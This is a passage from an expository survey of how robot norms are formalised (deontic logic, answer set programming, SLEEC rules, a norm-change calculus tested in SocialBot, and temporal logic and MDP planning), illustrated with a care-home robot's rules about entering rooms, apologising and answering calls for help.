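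Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge that this test has weaknesses. In their example, a cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog. If the code contains only that norm, stored as a single pair, and the owner gets a dog, the test removes the whole pair, including the ban on fences. The ban on fences survives if the norm is stored as two pairs. Similarly, if a manager wrote "do not enter uninvited or raise your voice" on one line, the robot would be free to shout after its first intrusion. A program could split such norms automatically, but Makinson and van der Torre remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it would suffice in harder cases. The exact wording of a norm therefore matters in I/O logic, which someone editing the file could easily miss.

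Makinson and van der Torre also ask whether a norm should be removed when the agent could still comply with it. Suppose a technician words N2 as "do not be in a resident's room uninvited". A robot that is already inside could comply by leaving, but the test removes the norm because it conflicts with the present facts. Only N3, the norm to apologise and leave, then requires the robot to leave. They suggest that removal may be right for facts that nobody can alter and wrong for facts that can still change. Anyone using input/output logic must therefore still decide which facts are settled.

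It handles permission better than SDL. Something is negatively permitted if the norms do not forbid it, and positively permitted if they expressly allow it or if it follows, in some sense, from what they allow. If the norms do not mention the residents' lift, using it is negatively permitted. Ross's paradox remains, however, because the last of the three steps still derives "deliver or shred" from "deliver". Parent and van der Torre have written a paper on the rule responsible.

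*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations that a program derives to be consistent with the facts, which resembles the test above. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids Chisholm's contradiction by encoding obligations in answer set programming as constraints that a program can set aside. Such approaches need to distinguish a breach from an exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to an earlier proposal by Bonevac, in which facts about a breach block the conflicting conclusion. If the robot enters because a resident is calling for help, N4 overrides N2 and the robot has nothing to apologise for. If it enters because it misheard, it has broken N2. A program that withdraws N2 in both cases cannot determine when the robot should apologise.

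### Theorem provers for robots

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. They argue that successful tests cannot guarantee future behaviour, whereas a proof can establish trust. The proofs should follow human patterns of reasoning so that overseers can check them. If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and people decide.

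In a care home this policy would be stricter than it sounds. N1 to N5 are obligations and prohibitions, and very few permissions follow from them. The robot could not prove that it may use the lift, or even carry laundry, until somebody wrote those permissions down. Stopping everything to consult the staff would also be a poor response to a call for help.

Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two hospital robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold another patient's expensive pain medication to save money. They compare four candidate codes of conduct, two ruthless and two humane, and ask which ones guarantee the best outcome, in which both patients get their care. Only the code called O*, which forbids both harmful acts, does so. The other humane code forbids withholding the medication but has no rule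 about switching off life support.

The example uses a logic, based on John Horty's work, that can express what a particular agent ought to see to. It assumes that the robots fulfil their stringent obligations, so the result helps overseers choose a code for robots that obey it, but is not evidence that a real robot will obey.

In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) proved the same result in SDL with existing software. They translated SDL into ALC, a description logic (a language for defining classes of things and the relations between them). A relation r links each world to its acceptable worlds. O(p) becomes ∀r.p (p holds in all of those acceptable worlds), and P(p) becomes ∃r.p (p holds in at least one). Seriality becomes the general axiom ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤, which requires every world to have at least one acceptable world.

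To show that O* guarantees the best outcome, they assumed that O* was in force and that a worse outcome was nevertheless permitted, then asked a theorem prover called Hyper whether this was possible. The core of the argument is short:

1. O* gives O(¬switch_off) and O(¬withhold).
2. In every acceptable world, avoiding both acts leads to the best outcome, so O(¬switch_off ∧ ¬withhold → best).
3. By K, O(best) follows, and this contradicts P(¬best).

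Hyper found the contradiction in 2.596 seconds, and another reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548.

A prover can also check the norms before anyone installs them. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) gave Hyper a version of Chisholm's puzzle about theft and punishment, including the statement that the theft had occurred, and it correctly reported an inconsistency. The care-home norms are consistent without e, because a robot that never intrudes can satisfy all of them, and the contradiction appears only once e is added. The check therefore has to include possible breaches, and preferably combinations of them.

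Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet deal with breaches. It requires robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all obligatory ones, subject to conflicts, and a robot that did so would never need N3. But they point out that people working with robots will still break norms, even if the robots don't. They cite Chisholm's paradox as a problem that any such control system must handle, and say they are trying to mechanise logics that can handle it.

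### Speed in live interaction

Theorem proving may be too slow for conversation. Two and a half seconds is a long time for a three-step argument, especially for a resident whose room the robot has just entered. However, the measurement is from 2015, and Furbach and colleagues do not say how much of the time was spent starting the programs and loading the problem. A single small example also cannot show how the time grows with the number of norms.

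Bringsjord and colleagues expected the objection. They estimate that a robot's code and its knowledge of its surroundings would total no more than four million formulas, and say that existing systems could reason over that many quickly enough. They report no response times for a robot, so their claim about speed is a forecast.

Checking norms for consistency is computationally hard in general but less so for simple norms. For SDL formulas the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the input, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. ALC with arbitrary general axioms is harder still (EXPTIME-complete). Much of the difficulty in SDL comes from nesting, as in "it ought to be permitted that …", and N1 to N5 contain none. To show that such norms are consistent, a program needs only the actual world and one acceptable world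 for each permission, or a single acceptable world if there are no permissions. This is no harder in principle than checking the consistency of ordinary propositional formulas, which modern solvers often do quickly even for large inputs.

Engineers could also run the proofs in advance. N1 to N5 depend on five yes-or-no conditions: whether the robot is about to enter, has an invitation, has entered, hears a call for help, and is speaking. At 2.6 seconds per verdict, a prover could work out one for each of the 32 combinations in less than a minute and a half, and the robot could then look up the answers. Twenty conditions would produce more than a million combinations and take about a month, so a complete table is practical only for a small set of norms.

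More expressive logics may have no such guarantee. In full first-order logic, which can make general statements about all residents or all rooms, a prover may search forever when no proof exists. A robot that relies on such a prover during a conversation needs a time limit and a default action for when time runs out. Waiting outside is a sensible default for N2, but N4 forbids it.

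## Exceptions and conflicts between norms

N2 forbids the robot to enter a bedroom uninvited, but N4 requires it to go in when a resident calls for help behind a closed door. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, and the Rome system needs a new version of N2 for every kind of emergency. People handle the case easily because they take N2 as a rule for normal circumstances, which logicians call a defeasible rule. Engineers mainly give a robot such a rule either by writing the exceptions into it beforehand or by having a program work them out from what people tell it over time.

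### Conclusions that new facts can remove

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If N2 and the lack of an invitation entail that entering is forbidden, they still entail it when the resident calls for help. Defeasible reasoning gives up this property, so a new fact can defeat a previously justified conclusion.

Logic programs usually achieve this through negation as failure. In answer set programming (ASP), "not p" holds when the program cannot derive p. The two norms could look like this, with ":-" meaning "if":

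```
forbidden_enter :- not invited, not emergency.
must_enter      :- calls_for_help.
emergency       :- calls_for_help.
emergency       :- fire_alarm.
```

Given no facts, the program derives forbidden_enter because it can derive neither an invitation nor an emergency. With the fact calls_for_help added, it derives must_enter instead. A technician can add another kind of emergency with one line, without changing N2. The program can also distinguish an exception from a breach if it records whether forbidden_enter held at the moment of entry.

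The weakness of negation as failure is that a program may fail to derive something that is true. If the microphone breaks, the program can never derive calls_for_help, so the robot waits outside even when the resident is calling. The same fault would also hide invitations, but missing a call for help could do much more harm than missing an invitation. A designer who uses negation as failure has to check, for every "not", what happens when the sensor behind it stops working.

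Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 is a more general version of the idea. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) explains that a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. A program may draw the conclusion if the prerequisite is true and the justifications are consistent with its facts and earlier conclusions. Suppose a technician writes N2 and N4 as defaults, each of which applies only if its conclusion passes this consistency test. When a resident calls and nobody has invited the robot in, whichever default the program applies first blocks the other. There are therefore two possible sets of conclusions, one in which entering is forbidden and one in which it is obligatory, and the logic doesn't favour either.

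A robot therefore needs a way to rank the norms. Olson and colleagues list three tie-breakers common in multi-agent systems research: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. A planner can also compare violation costs. The ASP program above needs no tie-breaker because its author decided in advance that emergencies come first.

### Rules with "unless"

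SLEEC ("social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural") rules also settle such questions in advance. They have the form "when this happens, do that, unless …". Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to derive them from broad principles such as dignity, with a robot that helps people dress as the example. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and users first identify the relevant principles, match them to what the robot can do and draft simple rules. They then look for concerns and conflicts, and add exceptions, called "defeaters", to deal with them. Townsend and colleagues present the process as a proof of concept and do not expect discussion to settle every conflict, since it can reveal that people disagree more deeply than they thought.

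One of their rules concerns curtains in a nursing home:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules of this kind into classical logic. They translate "A unless B" as ¬B → A, which leaves open what happens when B is true. People often hear "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as implying that the curtains stay closed if the user is undressed. This implication is not part of the sentence's meaning, because a speaker can add "and if she is undressed, it depends how distressed she is" without contradicting it. "A unless B, in which case C" does specify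 what happens when B is true, so it becomes (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

A rule with several exceptions then turns into a list of conditionals. If the trigger is C₀ with response O₀, and the exceptions are C₁ to Cₙ with responses O₁ to Oₙ, the translation is:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- and so on, down to C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → Oₙ

For the curtains this gives three lines:

- asks ∧ dressed → open
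- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep_closed ∧ explain
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

Here "open" stands for an obligation to open the curtains and "keep_closed" for an obligation not to open them. Because these are separate variables, a second rule that required opening the curtains could make both true without contradiction. Anyone using the translation to find conflicts has to add a line stating that the two exclude each other.

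The ASP version is nearly the same. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
open        :- asks, dressed.
open        :- asks, not dressed, distressed.
keep_closed :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
explain     :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
```

Troquard and colleagues ran their version for the case where the user is undressed and highly distressed. The solver returned only one answer, in which the robot has to open the curtains.

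The two translations differ when the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed. In classical logic, the request alone then doesn't entail what the robot should do. In ASP, "not dressed" succeeds because the program cannot derive "dressed", so the curtains stay closed. This is the safer error for privacy, but the robot will also tell the user that she is undressed, which may be false.

The classical translation is also monotonic. It turns exceptions into ordinary conditions, so the robot must establish that each exception is absent before it can derive the main response. Adding an exception requires translating the rule again. A program can do this automatically, but a person reading the compiled lines cannot tell the norm's original conditions from its exceptions, so the "unless" version is the better one to show to the care-home manager.

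Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of such rules entails a given obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and response is a single variable or its negation. One situation that satisfies the rules but not the obligation is enough to show that the obligation doesn't follow, but every known method for confirming that it does follow takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if all conditions are negated variables and all responses are unnegated variables, but even the curtain rule doesn't meet this restriction.

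The result matters less at the bedside if the robot has sensed whether each condition is true or false. The robot then only has to go through the compiled lines, and the compiled rule's length grows at most with the square of the original's. Hard cases arise when conditions are unknown, or when a designer wants to check every possible situation before the robot is deployed.

N2 and N4 would fit the same pattern: when the robot has a delivery, it enters, unless it has no invitation, in which case it leaves the item outside, unless the resident calls for help, in which case it enters. But this rule applies only when the robot has a delivery, so N4 must also be a separate rule to cover a resident who calls while the robot is idle in the corridor.

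### Deadlines and checks

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) make rule-writing part of a five-stage engineering process: specify what the robot can sense and do, write the rules, check them for faults, build the robot, and verify that it complies. If any stage fails and cannot be fixed, they say the project should stop, and they count stopping as a success of the process.

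Their example is a home robot from a project called ALMI, which helps a person with mild impairments to cook and calls for support in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

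"Within" means different things in orders and in bans. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines both kinds of norm over a sequence of time-stamped events. The robot fulfills an order with a deadline if it performs the action at least once between the trigger and the deadline, and violates the order if the deadline arrives before it has done so. A ban applies for the whole period, so the robot violates it by performing the action even once.

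Under these definitions, R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call by the third minute, while R3 forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict but also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would be more precise. When they describe the finished robot, they let the smoke alarm take priority over R3, but the written rules do not include this priority.

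R3 had a second fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would have stopped the robot from calling for the people who most needed it. The mistake resembles the broken microphone case because the rule equated missing assent with refusal. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must therefore be able to determine whether the person is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

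The rule language also has a fallback, "otherwise". N4 could become "when a resident calls for help, enter within one minute, otherwise alert the staff within one minute", and the second minute would start when the first ran out. This supplies the deadline that the Rome format lacked. The fallback resembles a contrary-to-duty norm, but Feng and colleagues' definition counts the whole rule as fulfilled if the fallback succeeds, so a robot that never entered and always alerted the staff would comply fully. In the standardised form that their tool analyses, a fallback can follow only an order, not a ban. N3 therefore cannot be attached to N2 and has to be a separate rule, triggered by an uninvited entry.

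Feng and colleagues built a tool that searches a set of rules for five kinds of fault. The examples below are theirs, apart from the last.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Deleting the rule would change nothing | Two rules together already ensure that the curtains open within 20 minutes of a request, and a third allows 30 |
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | One rule requires opening the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
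| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations | A call for support requires open curtains within 40 minutes, but a request 10 minutes later triggers a 30-minute ban on opening them |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot needs to do | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within another 15, so it cannot stay for 30 |
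| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that should not happen | N1 alone lets the care-home robot knock and walk straight in |

The tool translates the rules into a first-order logic in which events have times, then uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events meets a given description. To check a rule for a vacuous conflict, it looks for a sequence that triggers the rule while obeying every rule. If none exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool traces back to the words in the rules that caused the problem. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the editor built around the tool, in which people without technical training write rules, choose the checks and see the offending clauses highlighted.

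The tool can miss situational conflicts in which no response is directly blocked at the moment a rule is triggered. It can also find missing cases only by comparing the rules with undesirable behaviours that somebody has listed. If nobody had thought of an unconscious person, R3 would still have been dangerous, but the tool would not have reported it.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a driver-attention monitor and a drone for detecting tree diseases. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand until they agreed. The rules still contained 62 faults, about one for every four rules, which is good evidence that discussion alone does not catch these problems. The eight were co-authors of the paper, though they had not developed the method, so it is less clear how well outsiders would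 manage.

The rule sets also suggest that exceptions make up much of a social norm. The 233 rules had 111 exceptions, and 39 of those belonged to the dressing robot, which had only 31 rules. Dressing someone involves privacy, warmth, modesty and mood, and a care-home robot would probably resemble the dressing robot more than the data-processing checker, which had four exceptions to its 26 rules.

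The process has a fifth stage because a robot can still break well-written rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A model checker found that if someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, it could take five minutes to call for support, one minute longer than R3 allows. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes further by enforcing SLEEC rules while the system is running.

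### Norms that change as people talk

SLEEC rules suit norms that a group can agree on before the robot arrives. But residents will also tell the robot what they want from day to day, and they will change their minds too often to consult a lawyer and an ethicist each time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents a calculus for norms that change in this way.

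They distinguish what a person has said about norms from what the person believes. The program stores each statement and never edits or deletes it, then infers the person's present beliefs from the whole collection. A stored statement is called a norm frame and has three main parts. For "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", spoken by a woman named Karli, they are:

- **Context:** the person in question is Karli's husband.
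- **Behaviour:** the robot reveals a prescription of Karli's to him.
- **Evaluation:** optional. (The alternatives are obligatory and impermissible.)

Two statements can conflict when both contexts apply and the evaluations are incompatible. In a direct conflict, they concern the same behaviour, as in "Do not come into my room" and "You may come into my room". In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other, as it would be if the second statement were "You may come into my room with the laundry". In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours partly overlap. For example, "You may bring me tea" and "Do not wake me" conflict only when bringing the tea would wake the resident.

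To decide whether an act is permissible, the program looks for a permission that covers it, then checks whether a prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies in the present context does so in either of two cases:

1. The person stated it later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
2. The person stated it at any time, and it covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers.

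So a permission remains in force despite a relevant prohibition only if it was stated later and falls wholly within the prohibition's scope. It then works as an exception.

The program also needs a default for acts that nobody has mentioned. Under prohibitive closure, an act is impermissible unless the program can prove it permissible. Under permissive closure, an act is permissible unless the program can prove it impermissible, and a later permission makes an exception to any broader prohibition. Both are forms of negation as failure. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive matters such as personal information and permissive closure for simple acts such as walking. Permissive closure for lifts and corridors would spare the staff the long list of harmless acts that the proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues requires.

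The example of Karli's medical records illustrates how the calculus works under prohibitive closure. Her first three statements come from the paper's opening example, and the fourth repeats the first, as in a later example.

| Karli's latest statement | Prescriptions to husband | Health conditions to children | Anything to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | no | no | no |
| "Do not share my medical records." | no | no | no |
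| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." | yes | no | no |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children." | yes | yes | no |
| "Do not share my medical records." | no | no | no |

The second and third statements are exceptions to the first because they are later and narrower. The fourth comes after them and covers both, so it defeats them. The program can work this out only if it already represents prescriptions and health conditions as parts of a medical record.

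The order in which norms are given does not always matter. If Karli says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the prohibition is an exception to the permission, whichever she says first. The same is true when two norms only partly overlap. "Do not upset my husband" blocks any disclosure that would upset him, even if Karli said it years before she allowed her records to be shared.

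Olson and colleagues prove that the calculus never classes an act as both permissible and impermissible. The result is modest because, under prohibitive closure, "impermissible" means only that the program has failed to prove the act permissible. The proof does not show whether the verdicts match what Karli wants.

### SocialBot

To test the calculus, Olson and colleagues built SocialBot, a program that chats with people in Microsoft Teams. Users can tell it what they like and who may know about it, and they can ask about one another. Before it answers a question about Karli, its planner has to find the information and prove that Karli would permit the disclosure. SocialBot replies "I don't know" if there is no information to find and "Sorry I can't say" if the proof fails.

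The test used 1,536 synthetic dialogues that covered every combination of conflict type, statement and question in this small domain. In each one, a user states two preferences and two norms, and a second user asks a question. SocialBot replied correctly every time. The only baseline was random guessing among five possible replies, which is easy to beat. Olson and colleagues did not compare SocialBot with another calculus or a large language model.

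The researchers also supplied the correct replies themselves, and some are debatable. In one dialogue, "Plato" forbids sharing his preferences about drinks with "Socrates", then says, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers' correct reply is that SocialBot can't say. The prohibition covers all drinks and the permission covers all listeners, so the calculus treats the two statements as overlapping and applies the prohibition. But Plato has just narrowed the topic to juice, and he may well have meant to make an exception. The perfect score shows that the program, including its language parser, implements the theory correctly, but not that the theory matches what people mean.

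A smaller problem with SocialBot's two refusals is that it replies "I can't say" only when it has information to withhold, so a curious neighbour learns that the information exists. This hardly matters if the information is that someone likes juice, but if the neighbour asks whether someone takes antidepressants, the refusal could reveal the answer.

### The latest statement or the most specific one

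Olson and colleagues (2024) call the preference for specific norms a red herring. They argue that in many cases where a specific norm seems to override a general one, the two don't actually conflict. "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" are compatible, because there are other things to cook. When norms do conflict, their calculus gives priority to the later one. A narrow obligation that follows a broad prohibition makes an exception to it, and a broad prohibition that follows a narrow obligation cancels it.

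The argument is sound for the cooking example. It depends on the principle that if an act is obligatory, anything it entails is also obligatory. The same principle gives rise to Ross's paradox, and Olson and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only as far as the principle is plausible. It is harder to say whether recency is the right way to settle the remaining conflicts.

N2 and N4 suggest that it is not always. Suppose a resident tells the robot on Monday, "If I call for help, come straight in." On Thursday, annoyed by an interruption, she says, "Don't come in unless I've invited you." On Friday she falls and calls out. In the 2026 calculus both norms are active, and both concern the same behaviour, entering the room. N4, the permission, has the more specific context, but the calculus compares only behaviours. The later prohibition therefore defeats the permission, and the robot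 stays in the corridor. If she had made the two statements in the opposite order, the robot could have gone in.

No one would take Thursday's remark to cover emergencies. People often state a general rule while assuming that the understood exceptions still apply, but sometimes they mean to cancel those exceptions. If Karli repeats "Do not share my medical records" during a divorce, she probably wants to cancel her husband's exception, though perhaps not her children's. The words are the same in each case, and neither their order nor their scope shows what she meant. Neither paper tests its rule against the judgments of ordinary listeners, which would be a fairly simple experiment.

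Without such evidence, a designer can at least consider which error is worse. Wrongly revealing private information is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the robot can still share it later but cannot take it back. Letting the last prohibition cancel everything is therefore a reasonable default for private information. For calls for help, wrongly staying silent is the worse error, so a casual remark should not be able to override N4. A robot could also ask "Does that include your children?" when it hears the new prohibition, since the calculus can already list the permissions that a statement would defeat. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) also treats exchanges between person and machine as a way to resolve conflicts.

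The third tie-breaker, authority, is missing from the 2026 calculus, which follows one person's norms at a time. In a care home, the management sets N1 to N5, and a resident's daughter may have her own views. If she says that her father must not have sugar and he asks for it in his tea, the calculus can infer what each of them believes but has no rule for choosing between them. Writers of SLEEC rules face the same disagreement, but they can discuss it before the robot has to act.

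### Norms that only restrain

The 2026 calculus also reduces obligations to permissions. Olson and colleagues use norms as guard rails, so the robot consults them only after it has chosen a plan for some other reason. The norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" therefore permits the robot to answer if the children ask, but does not lead it to volunteer the information.

This loses little for privacy, where most norms are restraints, but much more in ordinary social life. Under this calculus, "You must greet visitors" means only that the robot may greet them, so a robot that never greeted visitors would break no norm. N4 becomes permission to enter when a resident calls, which is useless unless something else sends the robot to the door. Because the program doesn't store obligations, it also can't detect that the robot has failed to meet one, so arriving late doesn't trigger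 an apology.

Reducing obligations can also permit too much. In the calculus, a permission covers every specific way of doing the permitted thing. This is stronger than permission in standard deontic logic and often matches what people mean. For example, "You may share my medical records" seems to include the prescriptions. But an obligation treated this way also permits every way of fulfilling it, so "You must bring my father a drink" would allow the robot to bring him whisky unless someone had forbidden it.

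SLEEC rules have the opposite strength. Each pairs a trigger with a response, so the robot has something to do when someone calls for help or a visitor arrives. The two methods could work together. A SLEEC rule would send the robot to room 12 with the tea, except when the calculus could not prove that the resident permitted the visit. The resident could then change her mind daily without anyone rewriting the rule. N4 would need to stay outside this arrangement, so that no earlier or later remark about privacy could block its response.

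## Norms about time, and planning when some norm must be broken

Three of the five care-home norms involve time. The robot must knock before it enters (N1), apologise after an uninvited entry (N3) and respond at once to a call for help (N4). SLEEC rules have deadlines built in. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a more general language for describing how events may follow one another, and engineers use it to plan a robot's behaviour and to check a design before the robot runs. LTL specifies order precisely, but a plain LTL formula gives little guidance once the robot has broken a norm.

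### Norms as statements about sequences

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. Suppose the robot visits room 12, with one state per second, and then stays there:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | arrive | knock | invited | enter | speak |

LTL has four main operators. (Its F means "eventually" and has nothing to do with the F for "forbidden" in deontic logic.)

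- **X p (next):** p is true in the next state. X knock is true at second 0.
- **F p (eventually):** p is true now or in some later state. F enter is true at second 0 and false from second 4.
- **G p (always):** p is true now and in every later state. G ¬enter is false at second 0 and true from second 4.
- **p U q (until):** q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that. ¬enter U knock is true at second 0.

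The last formula looks like N1, but it also requires the robot to knock at some point, so a robot that never visited room 12 would break it. The weak until, W, drops that requirement. Even ¬enter W knock is too lenient, because one knock in the morning would license every entry for the rest of the day. The norm has to start afresh whenever the robot leaves:

(¬enter W knock) ∧ G(leave → (¬enter W knock))

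For N3, let "intrude" mean that the robot enters uninvited. The duty to apologise becomes G(intrude → F apologise), and the duty to leave has the same form. "Eventually" sets no limit, so an apology next Christmas would do. It also means that nobody watching the robot can ever establish a breach, since the apology might still come. "Within five seconds" requires a longer formula:

G(intrude → X(apologise ∨ X(apologise ∨ X(apologise ∨ X(apologise ∨ X apologise)))))

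Now a monitor can report a breach after five states without an apology. But the formula depends on how often the robot records states, and a robot that records ten a second would need fifty X's. Signal temporal logic avoids this by attaching time intervals to the operators. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) mentions its use for handovers of objects between a robot and a person.

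### After the first breach

N2 becomes G ¬intrude. If the robot intrudes once, the formula is false for the whole sequence, whatever the robot does later. A planner that only searches for sequences satisfying the formula therefore cannot rank staying out of the other bedrooms above entering all of them.

Maximizing the probability of keeping every norm does not help a robot that cannot keep them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that the highest probability it can achieve is then zero. Every course of action achieves that, so a single impossible norm leaves the planner without guidance on any of the others.

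An engineer could restart the formula after each breach. The robot would again have a reason to stay out of bedrooms, but it would need a separate record of the intrusion in order to apologize.

### A dispute over privacy law

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms altogether. People can violate a norm without making the system of norms inconsistent, and they can sometimes make up for the violation. His example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

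1. Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

He represents a prohibition with G, as in G ¬A. Since a permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, he represents it with F A, the formula that denies G ¬A. He also adds an operator ⊗ for compensation. ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if it happens and B is true then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

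- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- C → F A
- G ¬A → G ¬D
- F A → F D

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information together, then destroys the personal information unread. The first formula is true because B compensates for A. The second is true because there is no court order. The third is true because its "if" part is false, and the fourth because both collections took place. The formalisation therefore classes the conduct as compliant. But destroying the personal information excused its collection without making it permitted, so the medical collection was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

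Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". A care-home robot with permission to enter room 12 need never go there. They use ordinary LTL to sort every possible sequence into one of three classes:

- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
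- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

The problem case falls into the violating class because D happens without C. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction.

The reply shows that LTL can describe these norms. Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation, and he notes that standard deontic logic has the same problem. His remaining objection is harder to dismiss. Someone has to work out which permissions apply before writing formulas like these, and the formulas contain only the result. Section 3 refers to a permission, but the LTL version refers to the court order instead. If parliament also allowed collection with the person's consent, a deontic system would need one new rule, whereas the LTL author would have to revise all three formulas. LTL is good for testing conduct against norms, but engineers who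 expect to edit permissions should store them in another form and generate the LTL from it.

### Duties that begin and end

Temporal deontic logics have both deontic and temporal operators. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), a common way to build one is to combine a deontic logic with an existing logic of time or action. The combined logic can distinguish O(eventually apologise), a present duty to apologise at some point, from eventually O(apologise), a duty to apologise that will arise later.

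Rong and Ding (2025) also include agents in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, where STIT stands for "sees to it that". Their models contain many possible histories, each divided into numbered stages. At each stage, every agent has some possible actions, at least one of which is allowed. If r is the robot, [r]p is true when the robot's present action guarantees p, and O_r p is true when p holds whichever allowed action the robot takes.

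This language can express N3 as a response to a breach of N2. At every stage:

(O_r[r]¬enter ∧ enter) → X O_r[r]apologise

If the robot has a duty to stay out but goes in anyway, it has a duty to apologise at the next stage. The formula does not apply when an exception, such as a call for help, has lifted the duty to stay out. Because each stage has its own allowed actions, the robot still has duties after a breach, and the duty to apologise does not lead to the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox.

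The logic can also describe a person's power to change duties. The formula ◇[resident]X ¬O_r[r]¬enter, where ◇ means "it is possible that", is true if the resident can act now so that the robot no longer has to stay out at the next stage. Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ covers what someone is physically able to do, which differs from having the authority to do it. For example, a visitor in the corridor can also shout "come in", but may not have the authority to let the robot enter.

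A planner would need more than this logic provides. The logic does not represent probabilities or the strength of norms, and conflicting duties are contradictions, as in standard deontic logic. Rong and Ding prove that a program can always decide whether a formula is valid, but the program may be slow. For a closely related logic without duties, the worst-case time is doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length).

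### A price for each breach

Kasenberg and Scheutz keep the norms in LTL and let the robot suspend them at a cost. They model the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states, including a starting state;
- the actions available in each state; and
- for each state s and action a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that a leads to state s′.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action. MDPs usually include rewards, but this one instead has labels that list the propositions true in each state, so a program can evaluate LTL formulas as the robot moves. A policy tells the robot what to do next. The method finds one as follows:

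1. Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is an LTL formula and w is a positive weight.
2. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the states in order and tracks how the norm stands. The automaton for N2 starts as "intact", and an intrusion moves it to "broken", where it stays.
3. At every step, the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. Keeping a norm is free. Suspending it costs w and stops its automaton from moving. If the robot suspends N2 while intruding, it pays once, and N2 is still intact at the next bedroom.
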